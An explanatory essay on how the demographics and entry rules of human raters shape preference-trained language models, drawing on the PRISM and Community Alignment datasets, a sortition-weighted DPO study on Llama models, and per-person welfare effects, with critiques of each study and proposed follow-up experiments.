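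Older training data rarely lets researchers test how different raters would have changed a model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes the people Anthropic hired in 2022 to compare an early assistant's answers. They were mainly American workers with "master" status on Mechanical Turk, and Anthropic looked for the most prolific. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 raters in the public version of the data, 28 of whom supplied most of the comparisons. Replacing a few of those 28 might have changed the assistant, but outsiders can't check because the data set doesn't link choices to individuals.

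### PRISM

PRISM, a dataset that researchers led from the University of Oxford collected in November and December 2023, links every rating to the person who gave it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 English-speaking workers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants first answered questions about their background and values. They then held up to six conversations on subjects of their choice, two of them about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

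Kirk and colleagues' UK and US samples matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, apart from some skew that they partly corrected. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, because Prolific's workers outside the UK and US are concentrated in Europe and North America. They acknowledge that the full sample still leans white, Western and educated. Only 10% of participants said they were not at all familiar with language models.

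People in different places preferred different models. PaLM 2, made by Google, ranked four places lower among Americans than among all participants, while Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of the difference comes from the topics people chose. Older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Rules about who can take part therefore affect the questions in a data set as well as the ratings. Chance also affects the results, since random groups of 100 participants disagreed widely about which of the top ten models was best.

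### Choosing a model for other people

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate letting a small group choose one model for everybody. In each run, they drew a group from the US or UK sample and found the model with the highest average rating in that group. They then measured how well this model suited the whole sample and various parts of it. Four kinds of group were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Three kinds had 100 people each but included only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over.

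Smaller groups more often chose a model that suited people badly. Groups of 100 American men also chose worse models for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of 100 did. But groups of 100 white people seemed to choose better models for the whole sample than the representative groups. They were at least as likely to choose a model that reached any given level of average satisfaction. Non-white people, however, were worse off under the white groups' choices.

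A hypothetical case with two models shows how both results can be true.

| | Average rating of model A | Average rating of model B |
|---|---|---|
| White people (65%) | 70 | 66 |
| Non-white people (35%) | 60 | 66 |
| Everyone | 66.5 | 66 |

Model A is rated very slightly higher on average, and white people prefer it by four points. If the gap between a person's two ratings typically varied by 20 points, a group of 100 white people would pick A about 98% of the time. A representative group prefers A by only half a point, which random variation can easily hide, so it would pick A about 60% of the time. The white groups' choices therefore get higher average ratings from everyone together (66.5, compared with 66.3) but lower ones from non-white people (60.1, compared with 62.4).

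In this example, the representative group protects non-white people only when it makes a mistake. With 10,000 members, it would pick A almost every time, and non-white people would lose as much as they do under the white groups. A representative group makes the average more accurate, but protecting a minority requires a rule other than averaging for combining the ratings.

No single model would have been most people's first choice. The model that Americans chose most often won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, usually against three other models.

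The simulation has a narrow scope. It drew both the people choosing and the people whose satisfaction counted from the same few hundred Prolific workers, and 100 white raters would be a large share of all the white people in the US sample. The groups also chose among finished models, so the simulation doesn't show whether feedback from different raters would have produced a different model.

### Training on a group drawn by lottery

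In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) turned PRISM's ratings into pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and used them to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model itself to make preferred answers more likely, without a separate reward model.

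The researchers wanted the raters to resemble American adults on seven traits, including religion, education and marital status. Using LEXIMIN, a lottery that raises the lowest chances of selection, they drew 145 of the 1,394 raters with usable data. No larger group could meet the quotas, which gives some idea of how much the pool differed from the US population. A second version kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their inclusion probability, or chance of being picked by the lottery. For comparison, the researchers also trained one model on all the raters without weights and another on PRISM's own US sample, and kept Llama with no extra training.

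To test the models, Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write 40 questions about each of the 75 principles in Anthropic's public constitution. Every model answered all 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question five times by how well they fitted the principle, with the answers in a different order each time.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Average uses of each pair | Wins against full-pool training |
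|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 61.8% |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | about 54% |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 52.0% |
| Everyone, unweighted (full pool) | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | – |

The 54% follows from the Bradley–Terry scores that Sana and colleagues report, and the number of uses follows from the length of training. They conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values. The same order appeared in two smaller Llama models, and the gaps grew with model size.

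### Why the smaller group won

The two lottery methods should have much the same effect if representativeness is what matters. Let π_i be rater i's chance of being drawn, and L_i the model's average error on that rater's comparisons. Averaged over every group the lottery could produce, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

(1/145) × Σ π_i × L_i, summed over all 1,394 raters

Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version reduces exactly this. Someone who appears in a tenth of the possible groups counts for a tenth as much as someone who appears in all of them, whether through the draw or through the weights. Yet one method beat full-pool training by a wide margin and the other barely beat it.

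Both methods have the same training target on average, but the average model trained on 145 people could still differ from the model trained on the weighted pool. That difference would come from training on a small group, not from either method being less representative on average.

Luck is one possible explanation, because the researchers drew only one group, and the random groups of 100 in PRISM show how much such groups can differ. Their margin of error for the 61.8%, from 60.2% to 63.4%, covers variation between questions, not between groups. The two smaller Llama models don't show how results vary between groups either, because they learned from the same 145 people.

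The models also differed in how much data they had. Those with less data rank higher in the table, except that the last two had the same amount. All of them trained for the same number of steps, so the lottery group's model saw each of its pairs about 20 times and the full-pool model only twice. The Bradley–Terry scores also imply that full-pool training beat no training only 59% of the time. Switching from 1,394 raters to 145 therefore seems to have made a bigger difference than training on the 1,394 did, which is hard to attribute to better demographics alone.

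Sana and colleagues partly checked for this. Training had changed the two small-data models more than the others, so the team retrained both for fewer steps until the overall change was about the same. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. Even with fewer steps, the lottery group's model was trained on each pair about 12 times. The study has no control group of 145 raters picked at random without quotas, which would have separated the effect of size from the effect of representativeness.

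The raters' locations make it harder to believe that the lottery group won because it represented Americans better. Only 56 of the 145 raters were in the United States. The others shared Americans' demographic categories but lived elsewhere, 27 of them in the UK. Yet the lottery group beat a sample recruited entirely in the US in 57.6% of comparisons on a test of American principles. The US sample matched the population on only three traits, so the four extra traits matched in the lottery group may have helped. The researchers suggest that LEXIMIN's fairness to people with rare combinations of traits explains the gap, but the weighted version uses the same chances of selection and finished below the US sample.

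The measurement has weaknesses. GPT-5.2's fairly consistent rankings show that it applied some standard steadily, but not that people would agree with it. The researchers deliberately started from versions of Llama not yet trained for conversation, so a judge could reward a model for learning to chat properly as well as for its values. The principles came only from people who passed Anthropic's familiarity screen, so a model that scores well on them may be further from the views of people who failed it.

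The fairest comparison is between the weighted and unweighted versions, which used the same pairs the same number of times. The weighted version won 52.0%, with a margin of error from 50.6% to 53.4%. The difference between the versions isn't purely demographic, because the weighted version gave every rater the same basic influence before applying the lottery weights, while the unweighted one gave more influence to people who had supplied more comparisons.

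A better experiment would draw perhaps 20 groups of 145 by lottery and 20 at random, train a model on each group with the same number of pairs, and check whether models differ more between the two sets than within each set. Each run in the original study used one graphics processor, so a university laboratory could run this experiment.

### When the answers are too alike

The answers may also have been too similar for the weights to make much difference. Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, so if those answers all express similar values, it matters much less who is choosing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a chatbot to draw on their faith, and others would prefer a secular reply. If every candidate answer is secular, a religious rater's choice shows only which secular answer they found least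 unsatisfactory.

The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country on traits including age, gender and education. Participants chose between answers the researchers had selected to differ on two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to personal autonomy ("self-expression"). People within each country varied widely, while differences between countries were small, so nationality quotas would capture little of this disagreement. But nearly all of the 21 language models they tested leaned secular and towards autonomy when answering in English. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

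The researchers then tested whether PRISM's answers varied enough to teach a model these values. They replaced the human raters with an AI judge that always preferred the answer closer to one chosen value, such as tradition, as if only traditionalists could take part. Training on the judge's choices among PRISM's original answers changed the models only modestly. For survival values, the trained models beat the originals in at most 65% of comparisons, and in some cases did no better than chance. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" and had the judge choose among those, the trained models usually won between 70% and 90% of comparisons.

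If a completely one-sided judge can barely shift a model with PRISM's answers, a modest change in the mix of human raters should shift it even less. This fits the 52.0% result better than the 61.8% result, although the two studies used different tests. A small effect in PRISM also doesn't show that raters are interchangeable, because the same change of raters could matter much more with more varied answers.

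### Recruiting for Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used the method to build a larger data set called Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. A data-labelling company recruited them in two waves in 2025 and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

Meta wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI, a narrower group than its adult population. The company usually invited the right mix of people, but many of them never completed the work. In India, 69% of raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In the second wave, Meta looked for groups that the first had missed.

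All raters needed some English, even those who rated answers in Hindi or Italian, because the instructions were in English and raters had to explain their choices in it. Auditors graded a sample of those explanations, and the project removed people who repeatedly wrote poor ones. Together with attention tests and other checks, this excluded more than 350 people. A rater could know which answer they preferred and still be removed because they couldn't justify it well in a second language.

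The researchers also used the citizens' assembly algorithm to pick a subset in each country that was balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The American raters show what this did and didn't correct:

| | All 672 | Balanced subset of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 12% | 18% |
| At least some graduate education | 42% | 41% |
| No education beyond secondary school | 8% | 9% |
| Left-leaning | 33% | 34% |
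| Right-leaning | 17% | 15% |

Balancing on age brought in more older people but barely changed the mix of education levels, and right-leaning raters became slightly rarer. Zhang and colleagues had hoped to balance education too, but found it the hardest trait to control. They warn readers not to treat the subset as fully representative.

### How one rater affects another

Changing the mix of raters helps some people and harms others, which a single average can hide. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure these effects person by person. They call the effect of one person's inclusion on another's welfare a participation externality.

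They describe each answer by a list of features and estimate how much each person values every feature. They then calculate how far a trained model's choices lean towards each one, compared with choosing at random. The effect of including person n on person m is

Γ(n, m) = θ_m · (ψ − ψ_without n)

Here θ_m lists how much m values each feature, ψ is the lean of the model trained on everyone's data, and ψ_without n is the lean of the model trained without n's data. The dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding the results.

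Suppose Marta's choices push a model 0.02 towards plain wording and 0.01 away from jokes. A rater who values plain wording at 2 and jokes at 1 gains (2 × 0.02) − (1 × 0.01) = 0.03. A rater who values plain wording at 1 and jokes at 3 gets (1 × 0.02) − (3 × 0.01) = −0.01, and would have been slightly better off if Marta had never joined.

The same mathematics also describes ordinary training on pooled comparisons. If people's preferences fit the model and the training questions resemble those that users later ask, each person does as well, on average, as under a lottery in which a randomly picked rater decides each question. The rules for taking part determine which raters can be picked, and raters who label more answers are more likely to be picked. In such a lottery, the enthusiasts in the earlier example, who were 63% of participants, would decide 63% of the questions.

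Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to Community Alignment, describing its answers by 15 features. They estimated that raters split about 80 to 20 on a typical question. A lottery with equal tickets achieved 26% less total welfare than the model that maximised it. The lottery, ordinary training and the welfare-maximising model each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers by coin toss.

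The researchers then added a rule that nobody's welfare could fall below a set minimum. This protected the people who had been harmed but lowered average welfare. Most of the drop came from a few raters with unusual preferences, and removing one of them from the data set made nearly everyone else better off.

Organisers who judge an exercise by how satisfied its participants are with the resulting model have an incentive to set entry rules that keep out a few people with unusual preferences, because this will make the exercise look more successful. The people kept out may use the model too, but nobody asks them whether they are satisfied with it.

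The individual estimates are rough. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's comparisons into two random halves and calculated the externalities from each, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.39. Averages over large groups should be steadier, though they can hide individual effects that cancel out. The study also kept only people with at least 20 responses, which left 2,387 of more than 3,000 and favoured those willing to keep responding. The researchers used the fitted preferences to calculate what would happen without each person, rather than retraining a language model each time.

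### Gates inside the data

These methods can isolate the effect of changing whose feedback counts within a fixed pool, but none of them adds people from outside it. The PRISM simulation keeps the models the same and changes only the people choosing. The weighted training run keeps every comparison but changes how much weight each rater gets, and the externality formula removes one person at a time.

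Weighting can't make up for this, and another result from Wojtowicz and colleagues helps explain why. Developers who know which rater made each choice can reweight the data to reach any weighted average of the raters' preferences, but on a given question the model can't go further in either direction than the most extreme rater. If every rater would let a chatbot give medical advice at least half the time, no set of weights will produce a model that usually declines.

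Researchers could still use these data sets to imitate a rule for who can take part. PRISM has about 150 participants who said they were not at all familiar with language models, about as many as the lottery group. Training one model on their feedback and others on feedback from random groups of 150 familiar participants, with equal amounts of data, would test something close to Anthropic's familiarity screen. A clear difference would be good evidence that the screen affects the model. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it has no effect, because even the unfamiliar participants had joined Prolific and agreed to spend over an hour talking to chatbots.

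Testing how entry requirements affect a model would take new raters. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered, and anyone can download them. A survey firm that recruits by post and lends tablets to people without internet access could show the same prompts and answers to people who have never joined a labelling platform. The firm would use each person's own language and not ask for explanations in English. Researchers could then train one model with the newcomers' choices and one without, and compare the two to measure the effect of the entry requirements.
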